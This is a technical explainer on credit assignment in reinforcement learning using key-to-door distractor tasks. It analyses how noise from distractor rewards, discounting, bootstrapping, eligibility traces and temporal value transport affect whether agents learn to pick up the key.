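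Mesnard and colleagues made a much noisier version, High-Variance Key-To-Door. Its 10 apples are all worth 1 point or all worth 10 points in a given episode, so they total either 10 or 100. The prize behind the door is worth 1 point. They consider an agent that collects every apple but never takes the key, so its baseline is 55. If this agent happened to take the key and open the door, the estimated advantage would be $+46$ in a lucky episode and $-44$ in an unlucky one. For leaving the key, the estimates are $+45$ and $-45$. The key therefore changes the estimate by 1 point, compared with 90 for luck with the apples. Reaching a ratio of 1 would take about 8,100 episodes under the one-decision formula, even at $p = 0.5$. Mesnard and colleagues report that a policy trained on such estimates never learns to pick up the key.

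### Agents trained at different variances

Hung and colleagues tested the prediction on key-to-door with their LSTM (long short-term memory) agent, which has a recurrent network but no separate memory store. They trained it at all four values of $r$. It learned to get the prize only when the variance was small, and it did worse at each higher level. The mean apple reward and the length of phase 2 stayed the same, so neither can explain the decline.

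The comparison of zero, fixed and random apples also used the LSTM agent. Random apples did much more harm than fixed ones, which supports the same explanation. Fixed apples also slowed learning, and this fits the formula because the number a half-trained agent collects can still vary. If that number has a standard deviation of 5 apples, or 25 points, the variance is 625, almost the same as in the standard room.

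In Active Visual Match, where the agent has to find a coloured square in phase 1, a smaller amount of apple reward was enough to disrupt learning. Hung and colleagues used their Reconstructive Memory Agent, which stores a compressed record of every time step and looks up old records by similarity. It solved the game when apples were worthless, but when each apple was worth one point, which gave a reward variance of about 25, it began to learn only late in training. When they raised the variance and kept the mean the same, it failed completely. The LSTM agent and a third agent, which had a memory store but was not trained to reconstruct its observations, also failed at the standard variance of 630.

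A smaller signal may explain why Active Visual Match is the more fragile game. Knowing the colour gains the agent at most $10 - 3.25 = 6.75$ points over guessing, compared with 10 points for having the key. The signal depends on the square of this gain, so it is less than half as large as the key's at the same probability of success in phase 1. The signal is also zero until the agent has learned to use the colour, whereas the key works from the start.

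Poor tuning could have caused these failures, since a learning rate that works well with low noise may be too high for a noisy task. Hung and colleagues therefore tried five learning rates from $3.2 \times 10^{-7}$ to $1.25 \times 10^{-5}$. They ran the memory agent on Active Visual Match with one-point apples and the LSTM agent on key-to-door at the reported variance of 361. Their usual rate, $5 \times 10^{-6}$, worked best in both. A lower rate spreads learning over more episodes, so it averages out noise much as a larger batch does, but it also slows progress. Even the lowest rate, about 16 times smaller than the usual one, did not help within the training they allowed. A badly chosen learning rate is thus an unlikely explanation, although the test did not cover other settings, such as the number of episodes in each update.

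The discount factor for the LSTM runs is uncertain. The main text gives $\gamma = 1$, which Hung and colleagues kept in the 2019 published version, but the supplement describes the learning-rate test on the same game with $\gamma = 0.998$. At 0.998, a prize 450 steps away keeps about 41% of its weight, so the derivation for $\gamma = 1$ would not apply exactly. The decline from one variance to the next is still informative if all four settings used the same discount factor.

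### Delay, mean reward and variance

A large average reward harms learning only if the agent fails to predict it. In the one-decision example at $p = 0.5$, using raw returns instead of baseline-subtracted ones lowers the hard-case ratio from 0.0625 to 0.024 and raises the number of episodes needed from 16 to 41. In the standard apple room, where the mean is 180 points, the same change would raise the number from 25 to about 1,400. A good baseline removes this harm entirely but does not reduce the variance from the apples. Roberts and Tedrake find the same division in weight perturbation. Their formula adds the squared error of the baseline to the variance of outside noise, and the best baseline eliminates only the error.

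Early in training the value function is poor, so both the mean and the variance of the apple reward hinder learning in the standard room. The fixed-apple agent also had to learn to predict its apple reward, which may partly explain why it was slow.

The formula does not include the delay. With $\gamma = 1$, the door reward counts fully toward the credit for the key whether the wait is one second or 30, and the memory agent's success with worthless apples is consistent with this. With discounting, the signal shrinks as the delay grows. However, a long delay also adds actions between the key and the door, and Hung and colleagues' ratio leaves these out because it covers only the updates for phase 1 actions.

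Suppose the apples give no reward, but each of the 60 steps in the example offers two equally likely moves that make no difference. Each choice has its own logistic parameter. If the baseline ignores whether the agent has the key, every move receives a credit of $+2.5$ or $-2.5$ from the door. Each update then has a variance of $0.25 \times 6.25 = 1.5625$, which equals the squared signal for the key. Across all the parameters, the ratio is therefore 1/60, even though the only random reward is the one that depends on the key. This noise would not affect the key decision if the parameters were separate, but a neural network uses the same weights for every decision, so some of it would. A value function with a memory of the key removes the problem, because its prediction already includes the prize.

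*Drowning in Routine* (2026) studies this kind of dilution in agents that act over many turns. Its test environment, Diluted Doors, alternates *critical* states, where only one door is correct, with $L$ *routine* states, where every path leads to an equivalent future, so only a fraction $1/(1+L)$ of decisions matters. The experimenters can vary $L$ without changing the number of critical choices or adding random reward. According to the paper's theory, this fraction governs how much the signal-to-noise ratio improves when a method credits each turn separately instead of the whole episode. Key-to-door has both routine decisions and random rewards, so a failure there could come partly from dilution. The four-variance experiment is better evidence about the apples' effect because it changes only the variance of their reward.

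### Averaging over more episodes

The usual remedy for noisy gradients is a larger batch, which averages more episodes into each update. The signal-to-noise ratio rises in proportion to the number of independent episodes, so a large enough batch can overcome any fixed variance. Hung and colleagues object that this only postpones the problem, because a high enough variance will overwhelm any given batch.

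In the one-decision version of the standard room, a single update needs 77 episodes to reach a ratio of 1. Phases 1 and 2 of those episodes alone contain about 40,000 time steps, or 45 minutes of play. If the apple phase were twice as long and held twice as many apples, the variance would double. The agent would then need nearly twice as many episodes, each nearly twice as long, so almost four times as much experience.

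Running many copies of the game in parallel shortens training but doesn't reduce the amount of experience the agent needs. Hung and colleagues ran 384 copies, each of which sent its gradients to a central server that updated the network whenever one arrived. Each update therefore used a gradient from a single episode, and the averaging had to happen over many successive updates.

*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) uses a statistic called the *gradient noise scale* to predict the largest batch worth using. In its simplest form, this is the variance of the gradient from one sample divided by the squared length of the mean gradient, the reciprocal of Hung and colleagues' ratio. It is 16 in the hard case of the example. Doubling a batch much smaller than the noise scale nearly doubles the progress from each update, while doubling a much larger one adds little. In the paper's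 experiments, the noise scale predicted useful batch sizes for image classification, language modelling, Atari games and Dota 2, but this may not hold for all kinds of learning. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (2025) found little correlation between the predicted and best batch sizes for agents that learn action values instead of following a policy gradient.

Noise also increased with task length in measurements on other tasks. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compares two common policy gradient methods on simulated control tasks. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) uses a learned value function, while GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) replaces it with the average return of a group of episodes. The experimenters computed a reference gradient from about two million episodes and compared each method's updates with it. GRPO's noise scale grew with task length, and GRPO needed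 larger batches to catch up with PPO. PPO's updates were less noisy but less well aligned with the reference gradient. The experimenters used one training run per task length, so the exact rate of growth is uncertain.

A learned simulator can supply some of the extra episodes. *Look Back* (2026) tests this on a linear key-to-door task, in which the agent passes a key, distractor rewards of random value, a door and a treasure. The baseline method, RLOO, credits each episode with its return minus the average return of the others in its group, and it scored 82.0%. When the simulator generated the other episodes in the group, the score rose to 93.6%, averaged over five trials. The agent then needs less real experience, but the simulator has to learn that the key opens the door, or its episodes will not show the difference the key makes.

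## Discounting, bootstrapping and eligibility traces on the task

The signal-to-noise calculation used the plain return, including the apples, as the key's credit. Most agents reduce the noise in an early action's credit by discounting later rewards, replacing part of the return with the value function's prediction, or both. But these methods can also remove the part of the credit that comes from the prize.

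### Discounting

A prize 60 steps after the key pickup keeps 0.55 of its weight in the key's credit at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 0.086 at 0.96. Discounting also reduces the weight of the apple rewards, so it reduces the noise as well as the signal.

To compare the two losses, suppose each of the 60 steps in the one-decision example gives an independent random apple reward with the same variance. The table shows the results for the hard case.

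| Discount factor | Weight of the prize after 60 steps | Worth of the key at the pickup | Standard deviation of the apple reward | Episodes for a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5.00 | 10.0 | 16 |
| 0.998 | 0.89 | 4.43 | 9.4 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 2.74 | 7.6 | 31 |
| 0.96 | 0.086 | 0.43 | 4.4 | about 420 |

Discounting shrinks the prize more than the apples because the apples arrive first. A discount factor of 0.96 removes a little over half of the noise but more than 90% of the key's value. In this example, any discount factor below 1 makes the key harder to learn.

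Over the 450 apple steps of the DeepMind Lab game, a discount factor of 0.998 reduces the 10-point prize to about 4.1 points at the key pickup, and a factor of 0.96 reduces it to about a ten-millionth of a point. An agent that takes the key in one episode out of ten needs about 77 episodes to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 without discounting, about 200 with a factor of 0.998, and about $10^{16}$ with a factor of 0.96.

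Agents discount anyway because the same policy makes many other decisions. When an agent turns towards an apple, the reward comes within a second or two, and any later rewards are noise for that decision. Hung and colleagues describe discounting as a deliberate bias that reduces variance. Their memory agent did worse with larger discount factors in Passive Visual Match, where the only choice that matters is rewarded within seconds. The apples and the key need different discount factors, but the agent has to use the same one for both.

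Hung and colleagues regard discounting as the ultimate source of the problem. Their experiments only partly support this. Raising the discount factor towards 1 restores the key's learning signal, but it also restores the noise from the apple rewards, and their agents with factors close to 1 still failed when those rewards varied a lot.

### One-step bootstrapping

Bootstrapping replaces the rewards that actually follow a state with the value function's prediction for a later state. The simplest version looks one step ahead. It computes the *temporal-difference error*

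$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and moves the present prediction a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate, of the way towards its target: $V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\,\delta_t$. The error is positive when a step turns out better than the value function predicted. It can also serve as the credit for the action $a_t$, since its average equals the advantage if the value function is correct. Apples that the agent collects 30 steps later do not enter this error, so most of the noise disappears.

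The drawback is that a reward's effect on the values moves back only one state per episode. Suppose that the apples give no reward, that every state shows whether the agent holds the key, and that all values start at zero. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the first successful episode raises the value of the state at the door from 0 to 0.5. The second raises it to 0.95 and raises the value of the state one step earlier to 0.05. The value of taking the key, 60 steps before the prize, first changes in the 61st successful episode, when it rises by $5 \times 0.1^{61}$.

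*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proposes moving delayed rewards to the steps responsible for them. It claims that the number of updates temporal-difference learning needs grows exponentially with the number of delay steps. Its theorem shows that the first update is exponentially small, as in the example above. But later updates are much larger, so learning need not be exponentially slow.

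In the chain above, the estimated value $k$ steps before the prize after $n$ successful episodes is 5 times the probability of getting at least $k+1$ heads in $n$ tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability $\alpha$, because the two quantities follow the same recursion. The estimated value of taking the key reaches half its true value when $n\alpha$ is about 61. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this takes about 610 successful episodes, and reaching 90% takes about 710. With a fixed learning rate, the number of episodes needed grows in proportion to the delay, and the number of time steps grows with the square of the delay because each episode is also longer.

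If the learning rate shrinks so that the $i$th update uses a rate of $1/i$, the number of updates needed grows exponentially with the delay. Each value is then the plain average of its past targets, and the coin's probability of heads falls with every toss. Sixty-one heads take about $10^{26}$ tosses, and each further step of delay multiplies that number by about 2.7. Arjona-Medina and colleagues cite earlier work for this case, and also for a much milder, "superquadratic" growth when the learning rate is fixed and the agent always follows the same path. They are more interested in agents that follow random paths and may seldom revisit a given state. A table of values then fills slowly, but their theorem does not give the number of updates needed. A neural network, unlike a table, can also apply what it learns in one state to similar ones.

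Even if the number of episodes needed grows only linearly with the delay, it is large in the full game. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a delay of 450 steps takes about 4,500 successful episodes, or 45,000 episodes in all if the agent takes the key one time in ten. However, this slow propagation cannot explain the failures in Hung and colleagues' key-to-door experiments. They trained their value functions on the full discounted return of each episode, so information about the prize did not have to propagate back one state at a time.

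### When the value function cannot tell who has the key

One-step bootstrapping also has a less obvious failure that more training does not fix. In a well-built task, the apple room looks the same whether or not the agent took the key, so a value function that uses only the current observation must make the same prediction in both cases. Researchers call such states *aliased*.

In the one-decision example with $\gamma = 1$, the average return from the start of the apple phase is 15 with the key and 10 without it. A value function without memory converges to 12.5, the average of the two, both at the start of the apple phase and before the decision. The temporal-difference error at the decision is then zero whichever action the agent takes, so neither action becomes more likely.

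The reward still produces a prediction error, but only when the agent reaches the door. Just before the reward, a value function without information about the key predicts 2.5. The table compares its average errors with those of a value function that has this information.

| Value function | Error after taking the key | Error after leaving it | Average error per apple step | Error at the door with the key | Error at the door without it |
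|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the present observation | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2.5 | −2.5 |
| Also knows whether the agent took the key | +2.5 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The memoryless value function's errors at the door average to zero, so its predictions stop changing even though they are wrong in every episode. Collecting more episodes or lowering the learning rate does not correct these errors.

A visible sign of the pickup does not help one-step bootstrapping if it disappears before the apple phase. In the DeepMind Lab game, a black rectangle marks the pickup. A one-step value function could learn a separate value for images with the rectangle, but it would learn that value from the observations that follow, which lead into the same apple room whether or not the agent has the key. Training on full returns would avoid this problem, because episodes with the rectangle earn more. The predicted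 value would then rise at the pickup and fall when the rectangle disappeared.

The second row of the table shows that a value function with a memory of the key solves the problem in principle. The error at the decision equals the true advantage, +2.5 or −2.5, in every episode. If the agent happens to collect more apples than expected, the resulting errors occur at the steps where it collects them and don't affect the error at the decision. A distractor phase of any length would therefore do no harm.

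The value function is difficult to learn because the mean returns with and without the key differ by only 5 points, while the returns in each group have a standard deviation of 10. After $n$ episodes, half with the key, the squared gap divided by the variance of its estimate is $25n/400$. This reaches 1 at 16 episodes, the same number as for the policy gradient with the full return. The apple noise therefore still has to average out, but now in the value function. Once the value function has learned the gap, it gives credit without that noise in every later episode.

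Training also does little to make the value function track the key. Learning usually minimises the squared prediction error. At the start of the apple phase in the hard case, including information about the key reduces that error from 106.25 to 100, or by 6%. In the standard DeepMind Lab room, for an agent that takes the key one time in ten, it reduces the error from 639 to 630, or by 1.4%. The improvement is much larger near the door, where few apples remain. But a recurrent network can achieve that improvement only if it stored the pickup hundreds of steps earlier and retained it through a phase in which no good action depends on it.

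Hung and colleagues' memory agent learned to look up its memories of phase 1 at the door and use them to predict whether it would get the prize. It still did not learn to pick up the key reliably. Remembering whether it has the key improves the agent's prediction at the door, but the pickup gets no one-step credit unless the prediction also changes right after the pickup.

### Traces between one step and the full return

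An *eligibility trace* lets a later error correct earlier predictions directly. In the simplest case the value function is a table, and each state has a number that rises by 1 when the agent visits it and otherwise shrinks by a factor $\gamma\lambda$ at every step. The *trace parameter* $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. When an error occurs, every state's value changes in proportion to its number. For a value function with adjustable numbers $w$, this method, called TD($\lambda$), is

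$$e_t = \gamma\lambda\, e_{t-1} + \nabla_w V(s_t) \qquad \Delta w = \alpha\,\delta_t\, e_t$$

At $\lambda = 0$, learning with eligibility traces reduces to one-step bootstrapping. *Expected Eligibility Traces* (van Hasselt, Madjiheurem et al., 2020) illustrates the difference with a key that leads to an unexpected reward behind a door. One-step learning updates only the state in which the door opened, while a trace also updates the path that led there, including where the key was picked up.

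*Generalised advantage estimation* applies the same weighting to the policy. The credit for an action is a sum of the errors from that step onward, with weights that shrink by $\gamma\lambda$ per step:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

With the common choices $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.9$, the weight is multiplied by 0.891 at each step. After 60 steps about 0.001 of it remains, so the surprise of 2.5 points at the door adds only about 0.0025 to the credit for taking the key. After 450 steps about $3 \times 10^{-23}$ of the weight remains.

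At $\lambda = 1$ the value predictions cancel. Each error adds the discounted prediction for the next state, and the following error subtracts it again, so that only the rewards and the first prediction remain:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k \delta_{t+k} = G_t - V(s_t)$$

This credit is the full return minus a baseline, including all the noise from the apples. Methods that learn from complete returns are called *Monte Carlo* methods. Hung and colleagues set $\lambda$ equal to $\gamma$, so their agents with $\gamma = 1$ used this credit. At $\gamma = 0.998$, the weight on an error 450 steps after the pickup was $0.998^{900}$, or about 0.17, compared with 0.41 from discounting alone.

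The best $\lambda$ for crediting the key depends on whether the value function accounts for having it. If it does, the first error already contains the correct credit, and any $\lambda$ above 0 only adds noise from the apples. If the value function has no memory, the first error contains no credit for the key, and the credit must come from the error at the door. The trace then acts as a second discount, with $\gamma\lambda$ replacing $\gamma$ in the earlier calculation. At $\gamma\lambda = 0.891$, the hard case would need about a million episodes to reach a ratio of 1, compared with 16 when $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1. van Hasselt and colleagues also cite aliased states as a reason an agent might mix sampled returns with its predictions.

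Arjona-Medina and colleagues also analyse Monte Carlo learning, starting from a recursion for the variance of the return. Without discounting, the variance at one step is the sum of the variance of the immediate reward, the variance in the value of what comes next, and the average variance of the return from the next step on. In the one-decision example, each apple step adds $100/60$, or about 1.7, to the variance of the key's return, so the variance grows only linearly with the length of the apple phase.

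The exponential growth in their Monte Carlo claim is in the number of earlier states whose estimates become noisier because of one random event. Suppose there are 1,000 possible states at each time step and that two randomly chosen states lead to each. An event in one state then affects about 2 states one step earlier, 4 states two steps earlier and 8 states three steps earlier. Overlaps increase until the number levels off at about 800 per step, after which the total grows only linearly. This matters to an agent that has to estimate the value of every state, but it does not make the key harder to credit, because that difficulty comes from the noise in estimating the value of one decision.

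Their experiments test learning speed directly, using tables of values and 100 runs per setting. In one task, a bomb explodes at the end of the episode. The agent can walk over and try to defuse it, which earns 1,000 points half the time, or run away and collect small immediate rewards. Another task, The Choice, resembles the one-decision example. The agent picks the left or right branch of a tree, then moves down it at random. Each node adds to a total reward that the agent receives only at the bottom. In both tasks, their method reached 90% of the best average return sooner than Monte Carlo or trace-based learning at every delay, and its lead appeared to grow exponentially with the delay.

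The comparison with traces is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiments kept $\lambda$ at 0.9 for every delay. Without discounting, a trace's weight then falls to 0.0018 after 60 steps, compared with 0.55 at $\lambda = 0.99$. An exponential slowdown could therefore come partly from using a $\lambda$ that suits short delays. The comparison with Monte Carlo doesn't have this problem, because Monte Carlo has no such decay. A table also gives each branch of the tree its own values, so these tasks don't include the aliasing that makes the apple room difficult.

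### Expected and selective traces

An ordinary trace gives weight to whatever the agent did recently, relevant or not. Two later proposals change which states receive the weight. van Hasselt and colleagues replace the trace with its average over all the ways the agent might have reached its present state:

$$z(s) = \mathbb{E}[e_t \mid s_t = s] \qquad \Delta w = \alpha\,\delta_t\, z(s_t)$$

The agent learns $z$ by moving its estimate slightly towards the actual trace each time it visits a state. If it finds a reward behind a door, it can also update other routes that have led to the same place, such as one that included picking up a spare key. When the state contains everything relevant to the future, the average update is the same as with ordinary traces and its variance is the same or lower.

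In the first test of expected traces, an agent wandered at random from one corner of a grid to the opposite one, where it received a reward one time in five. The first reward came in the seventh episode. One-step learning updated one state, an ordinary trace updated the states on that episode's path, and the expected trace also updated states on paths from the six unrewarded episodes. In a second test, the agent entered one of up to 128 parallel chains at random, all leading to the same final state. The prediction error with ordinary traces grew quickly with the number of chains, and expected traces had lower errors throughout. Expected traces also sped up learning on the Atari games Pong and Ms. Pac-Man.

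None of these tests has a rewarded distractor, and expected traces would probably help little on key-to-door. They reduce variance by averaging over the routes to a state, whereas the noise from the apples is in the rewards. Their weights still shrink by a factor of $\gamma\lambda$ per step, so a key pickup 60 steps back keeps about 0.001 of its original weight. *Hindsight-DICE* (2023) also objects that expected traces favour recent events, as ordinary traces do.

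Aliasing makes expected traces worse than ordinary ones. If the last apple observation looks the same with and without the key, its expected trace averages over both histories. In the one-decision example, this trace gives equal weight to taking and leaving the key, so a better-than-expected outcome at the door raises the estimates for both. An ordinary trace records which action the agent took. Consistent with this, van Hasselt and colleagues' paper shows that, for linear value functions and under a technical condition, expected traces lead to the same final predictions as one-step bootstrapping. Blending in some of the ordinary trace, which they also propose, restores part of the missing information but also brings back some of the ordinary trace's variance.

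Chelu, Borsa and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Credit Assignment*, weight the trace by relevance more directly. They multiply each state's contribution by a chosen weight $\omega(s)$, so a state with weight 0 receives no credit:

$$\tilde e_t = \gamma\lambda_t\,\tilde e_{t-1} + \omega(s_t)\,\nabla_w V(s_t)$$

Weighting updates arbitrarily can make learning unstable. Suppose two states share a single parameter $w$, with values $w$ and $2w$, and the first leads to the second without reward. An agent that updates only the first state moves $w$ towards $2\gamma w$. If $\gamma$ is above 0.5 and $w$ starts above zero, this target always exceeds $w$, so $w$ grows without limit. Chelu and colleagues prevent this by tying the trace's decay to the weights, with $\gamma\lambda_t = 1 - \omega_t + \beta\omega_t$ for some constant $\beta$ below 1. The trace is then multiplied by $\beta$ at a state with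 weight 1 and does not shrink at a state with weight 0.

One test of this used a version of Ms. Pac-Man in which random noise replaced half of the frames. An agent that weighted every step equally did far worse than on the normal game. Giving the noisy frames a weight of 0 and adjusting the decay to match restored its original performance. In a maze of four rooms, an agent that used previously learned routes and assigned credit only at the doorways found the goal sooner than one that assigned credit at every step.

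The tied decay would help in key-to-door because, with a weight of 0 on every apple step, the trace of the pickup would cross the whole distractor phase without shrinking. But the errors from the apples would multiply that same trace, so the credit for the key would again include the full apple noise, as it does with $\lambda = 1$. The weights only control which states receive credit, so they cannot filter out the rewards from the apples. Chelu and colleagues also supply the weights in advance and leave learning them to future work, but setting them by hand on key-to-door would give the agent much of what the task is supposed to make it discover.

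## Temporal value transport: sending value back along memory reads

With selective traces, someone has to decide in advance which steps deserve credit. Temporal value transport (TVT), which Hung and colleagues proposed along with key-to-door, instead gives credit to the steps the agent recalls from memory. When the agent reaches the door and recalls picking up the key, TVT adds the value the agent predicts at the door to the reward at the pickup. The ordinary learning rule then treats the pickup as if it had been rewarded immediately.

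### The memory agent

TVT needs an agent that records its past and can search the record. Hung and colleagues used their Reconstructive Memory Agent, which had already solved Passive Visual Match. At every step, a network compresses the current picture, the last action, the last reward and what the agent has just recalled into a *state summary* of 200 numbers. The agent writes each summary to a memory table with one row for every step of the episode.

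Three *read heads* search the table independently at every step. Each head produces a query, which is also a list of 200 numbers, and a positive number $\beta$, the *read strength*. It measures the similarity $c_j$ between the query and each row $j$, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for unrelated vectors. It then keeps the 50 most similar rows and gives each of them a *read weight*:

$$w[j] = \frac{e^{\beta c_j}}{\sum_i e^{\beta c_i}}$$

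The weights sum to 1, and the head returns the weighted average of the rows. A high read strength concentrates the weight on the best matches. If one row matches perfectly and the other 49 have a similarity of 0, the matching row gets 13% of the weight at a strength of 2 and 80% at a strength of 5.3.

During training, the agent also has to reconstruct the picture, the action and the reward from the state summary. This trains it to keep details such as a key or a coloured square in the summary before it has learned from rewards that they matter. In Passive Visual Match, an agent with a memory table but no reconstruction learned the game when there was no delay, but did worse as the delay grew.

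A good memory alone does not teach the agent to take the key. Sparse Attentive Backtracking, an earlier method, also uses attention to past events, but it sends training errors back to the network's earlier internal states. Hung and colleagues object that this changes what the network represents without training its choice of actions. They change the rewards instead, because the policy gradient uses rewards to credit actions.

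### From a memory read to a reward

TVT runs after the agent has finished an episode and before it learns from it. For each read head, the algorithm does the following:

1. It ignores reads of the recent past. If the row with the largest weight is less than $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps old, it sets the read strength at that step to 0.
2. It finds every unbroken run of steps with a read strength of at least 2. The step with the highest strength in each run, $t'$, is a *splice event*.
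3. It adds a share of the value predicted just after the splice event to the rewards of earlier steps:

$$r_t \leftarrow r_t + \alpha\, w_{t'}[t]\, \hat V_{t'+1} \qquad \text{for } t < t' - \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The formula uses the prediction from step $t'+1$ because what the agent reads at one step doesn't enter its state summary until the next. The factor $\alpha$, which Hung and colleagues set to 0.9, slightly reduces the value with each transport. The algorithm skips the 25 steps before a read, or about 1.7 seconds, because ordinary discounting can already credit actions that close to a reward. The 25 steps follow from the TVT agent's discount factor, which was 0.96 in every task. A very small penalty on read strengths above 2 discourages unnecessary splice events.

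One formula in both the 2018 preprint and the *Nature Communications* version has its inequality reversed, as $t > t' - 1/(1-\gamma)$. With that sign, the algorithm would reward only the last 25 steps before the read and never the step where the agent picks up the key. The direction is correct in the sentence introducing the formula, in the preprint's pseudocode, and in DeepMind's patent application, *Controlling Agents over Long Time Scales Using Temporal Value Transport* (Wayne, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020). The application claims changes to rewards only at steps more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ before the splice event.

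### What transport adds in the one-decision example

Suppose the agent in the one-decision example has learned to predict the reward at the door, which is 5 with the key and 0 without it. In an episode with the key, one read head puts a weight of 0.8 on the step where the agent picked up the key. Transport then adds $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 5 = 3.6$ to the reward at that step. In an episode without the key, the predicted value is about 0, so transport adds almost nothing, whichever steps the agent reads from memory.

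The apples do not affect the transported amount, because the value prediction at the door covers only future rewards, and the apple phase is over by then.

At a discount factor of 0.96 without transport, the key is worth only 0.43 at the moment of the decision, and the hard case needs about 420 episodes to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1. Transport raises the key's value to 4.03 and reduces the number of episodes to about 5. The standard deviation of the apple reward stays at 4.4, so transport restores the signal that discounting removed while keeping the reduction in noise. The undiscounted return needs 16 episodes because it keeps all the noise along with the full signal.

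Some noise remains, so single episodes can still mislead the agent. In the two episodes from the first section, the credits were +9.5 for leaving the key and −1.5 for taking it. If the apple rewards arrive evenly over the 60 steps, discounting and transport change these credits to about +2.4 and +0.6. The credit for taking the key now has the right sign, but the credit for leaving it is still positive when it should be negative.

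Hung and colleagues measured the variance of returns over 20 episodes of key-to-door from a TVT agent. In phase 1, the return that the agent learned from had a variance nearly two orders of magnitude smaller than that of the undiscounted return, which they attribute to discounting. An agent with the same discount factor and no transport would presumably have a similarly low variance, but the prize would barely affect how much credit it gave to picking up the key.

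### Why the agent looks up the key at the door

In phase 3, remembering the key helps the agent predict value, though it doesn't help it choose actions. Suppose the agent takes the key in one episode out of ten and always collects the 10-point prize when it has the key. Without a memory of the key, its best prediction at the door is 1 point, with an average squared error of 9. Recalling whether it picked up the key removes nearly all of that error.

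At the start of the apple phase, the same information improved an undiscounted prediction by only 1.4%. The agent can therefore learn to consult its memory at the door even though it gains little from recalling the key while collecting apples.

Hung and colleagues describe the agent as learning in stages. At first it picks up the key by chance in a small fraction of episodes. From these it learns to retrieve memories of phase 1 when it meets the door. These memory reads then trigger splice events, which send value back to the behaviour that led to the key, and the agent takes the key more often.

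The prediction at the door has to improve before transport can help. An agent that predicts the same average value with and without the key sends back the same value in both cases, so it has no reason to prefer either action. Measurements from Active Visual Match fit this order: the highest read strength in each episode began to reach the threshold early in training, before the agent reliably earned the phase 3 reward.

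Transported value also changes the value function, because the agent trains it on the modified rewards. In Hung and colleagues' trained agent, the predicted value in phase 1 was higher than the discounted reward that followed. This helps credit the movements that lead to the key. If transport adds 3.6 at the pickup, it adds $3.6 \times 0.96^{20} \approx 1.6$ to the discounted return of a turn towards the key 20 steps earlier. The read therefore only has to land near the end of the sequence, not on every useful movement.

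In the DeepMind Lab game, discounting also reduces the amount sent back. If the agent reads its memory one second before it reaches the prize, it predicts a value of about $10 \times 0.96^{15} = 5.4$ points, and with a read weight of 0.8, about 3.9 points are sent back. That is far more than the ten-millionth of a point that discounting alone leaves at the pickup.

### Results on the distractor tasks

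Hung and colleagues compared TVT with the same memory agent without transport, an agent with a memory table but no reconstruction, and an LSTM agent with no memory table. Each learning curve averages five independent runs. The table describes how the agents behaved after training with the standard apples.

| Task | With TVT | Without TVT |
|---|---|---|
| Key-to-door | Takes the key and gets the prize | Does not take the key reliably |
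| Active Visual Match | Seeks out the coloured square | Moves about at random in phase 1 |
| Key-to-Door-to-Match | Takes the key, sees the square and matches it | Does not pursue the key and matches at chance level |
| Latent Information Acquisition | Usually touches all three objects in phase 1 | Touches about one |

The descriptions of phase 1 behaviour in Active Visual Match and Latent Information Acquisition are of the memory agent. It is the most informative comparison because it has the same network and memory as the TVT agent, so the difference in behaviour comes from transport. TVT ran as fast as the memory agent, but both needed more computation than the LSTM agent, which processed about 40% more steps per second.

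In Active Visual Match, the TVT agent learned faster with five-point apples than the memory agent did with worthless ones. Worthless apples add no noise, so transport must do more than reduce the effect of noise from the apples. One likely reason is that the memory agent needed a discount factor near 1 to learn the task, so its phase 1 actions received credit or blame for everything that happened in phase 3. TVT also learned the task with a 60-second apple phase, and raising the variance of the apple reward had little effect on it.

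Key-to-Door-to-Match needs two transports in a row. At the final match, the agent reads its memory of the coloured square, and TVT sends value back to the step where it saw the square. Seeing the square then has its own predicted value. At the door in the third phase, the agent can predict that value better by recalling whether it took the key, and TVT uses this memory read to send value back to the first phase.

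With $\alpha = 0.9$ and all the read weight on one step each time, a correct match worth 10 points adds $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ at the square and $0.9 \times 9 = 8.1$ at the key. In each of these phases, the trained agent's predicted value rose above the discounted reward that followed, forming two humps of similar height. Hung and colleagues attribute the similar heights to the large value of $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the additions would be 5 at the square and 2.5 at the key.

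The agent has to learn the later link first, because discounting at 0.96 over the 225 apple steps before the match reduces the final reward to about a thousandth of a point. Until the first transport makes the square valuable, the key has almost no effect on predictions at the door, so the agent does not learn to retrieve the memory of it. The memory agent without transport never reached this stage, although it could match the colour when it happened to take the key and open the door.

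In the Latent Information Acquisition task, Hung and colleagues recorded 50 episodes of each agent after training. The TVT agent swept through the places where objects could appear, while the memory agent kept moving into the same corner and touched an object there by accident. The agents without TVT then touched everything in phase 3 and averaged 15 points, which is what this strategy earns.

Two Negative Keys is a harder test for a method that sends back predicted value, because every outcome is a loss. With a read weight of 0.8, transport adds about −0.7 for taking the red key, −7.2 for the blue key and −14.4 for neither. The red key is then the best choice, provided that the agent also reads a record of phase 1 in episodes where it took neither key. If it read nothing in those episodes, transport would add 0, and taking neither key would appear better to the agent than taking the red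 one.

The game makes such a read easier by showing a black rectangle at the end of phase 1 if the agent has touched neither key. Touching neither key therefore leaves a distinctive record, just as touching either one does. TVT learned to take the red key and averaged −1 in phase 3, using a setting that encouraged random actions five times as strongly as in the other tasks. It is unclear whether TVT would have succeeded without the black rectangle.

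### Transport where no action deserves it

TVT can send value back to an event that the agent recalls because it helps predict the present reward, even if the event did not cause that reward. Suppose that in randomly chosen episodes, a lamp lights up in phase 1 and the door later gives a larger reward. The agent sees the lamp only if it turns towards it. Recalling the lamp improves the agent's prediction at the door, so TVT reinforces the turn. The agent learns to look at the lamp even though looking changes neither the reward nor any later decision.

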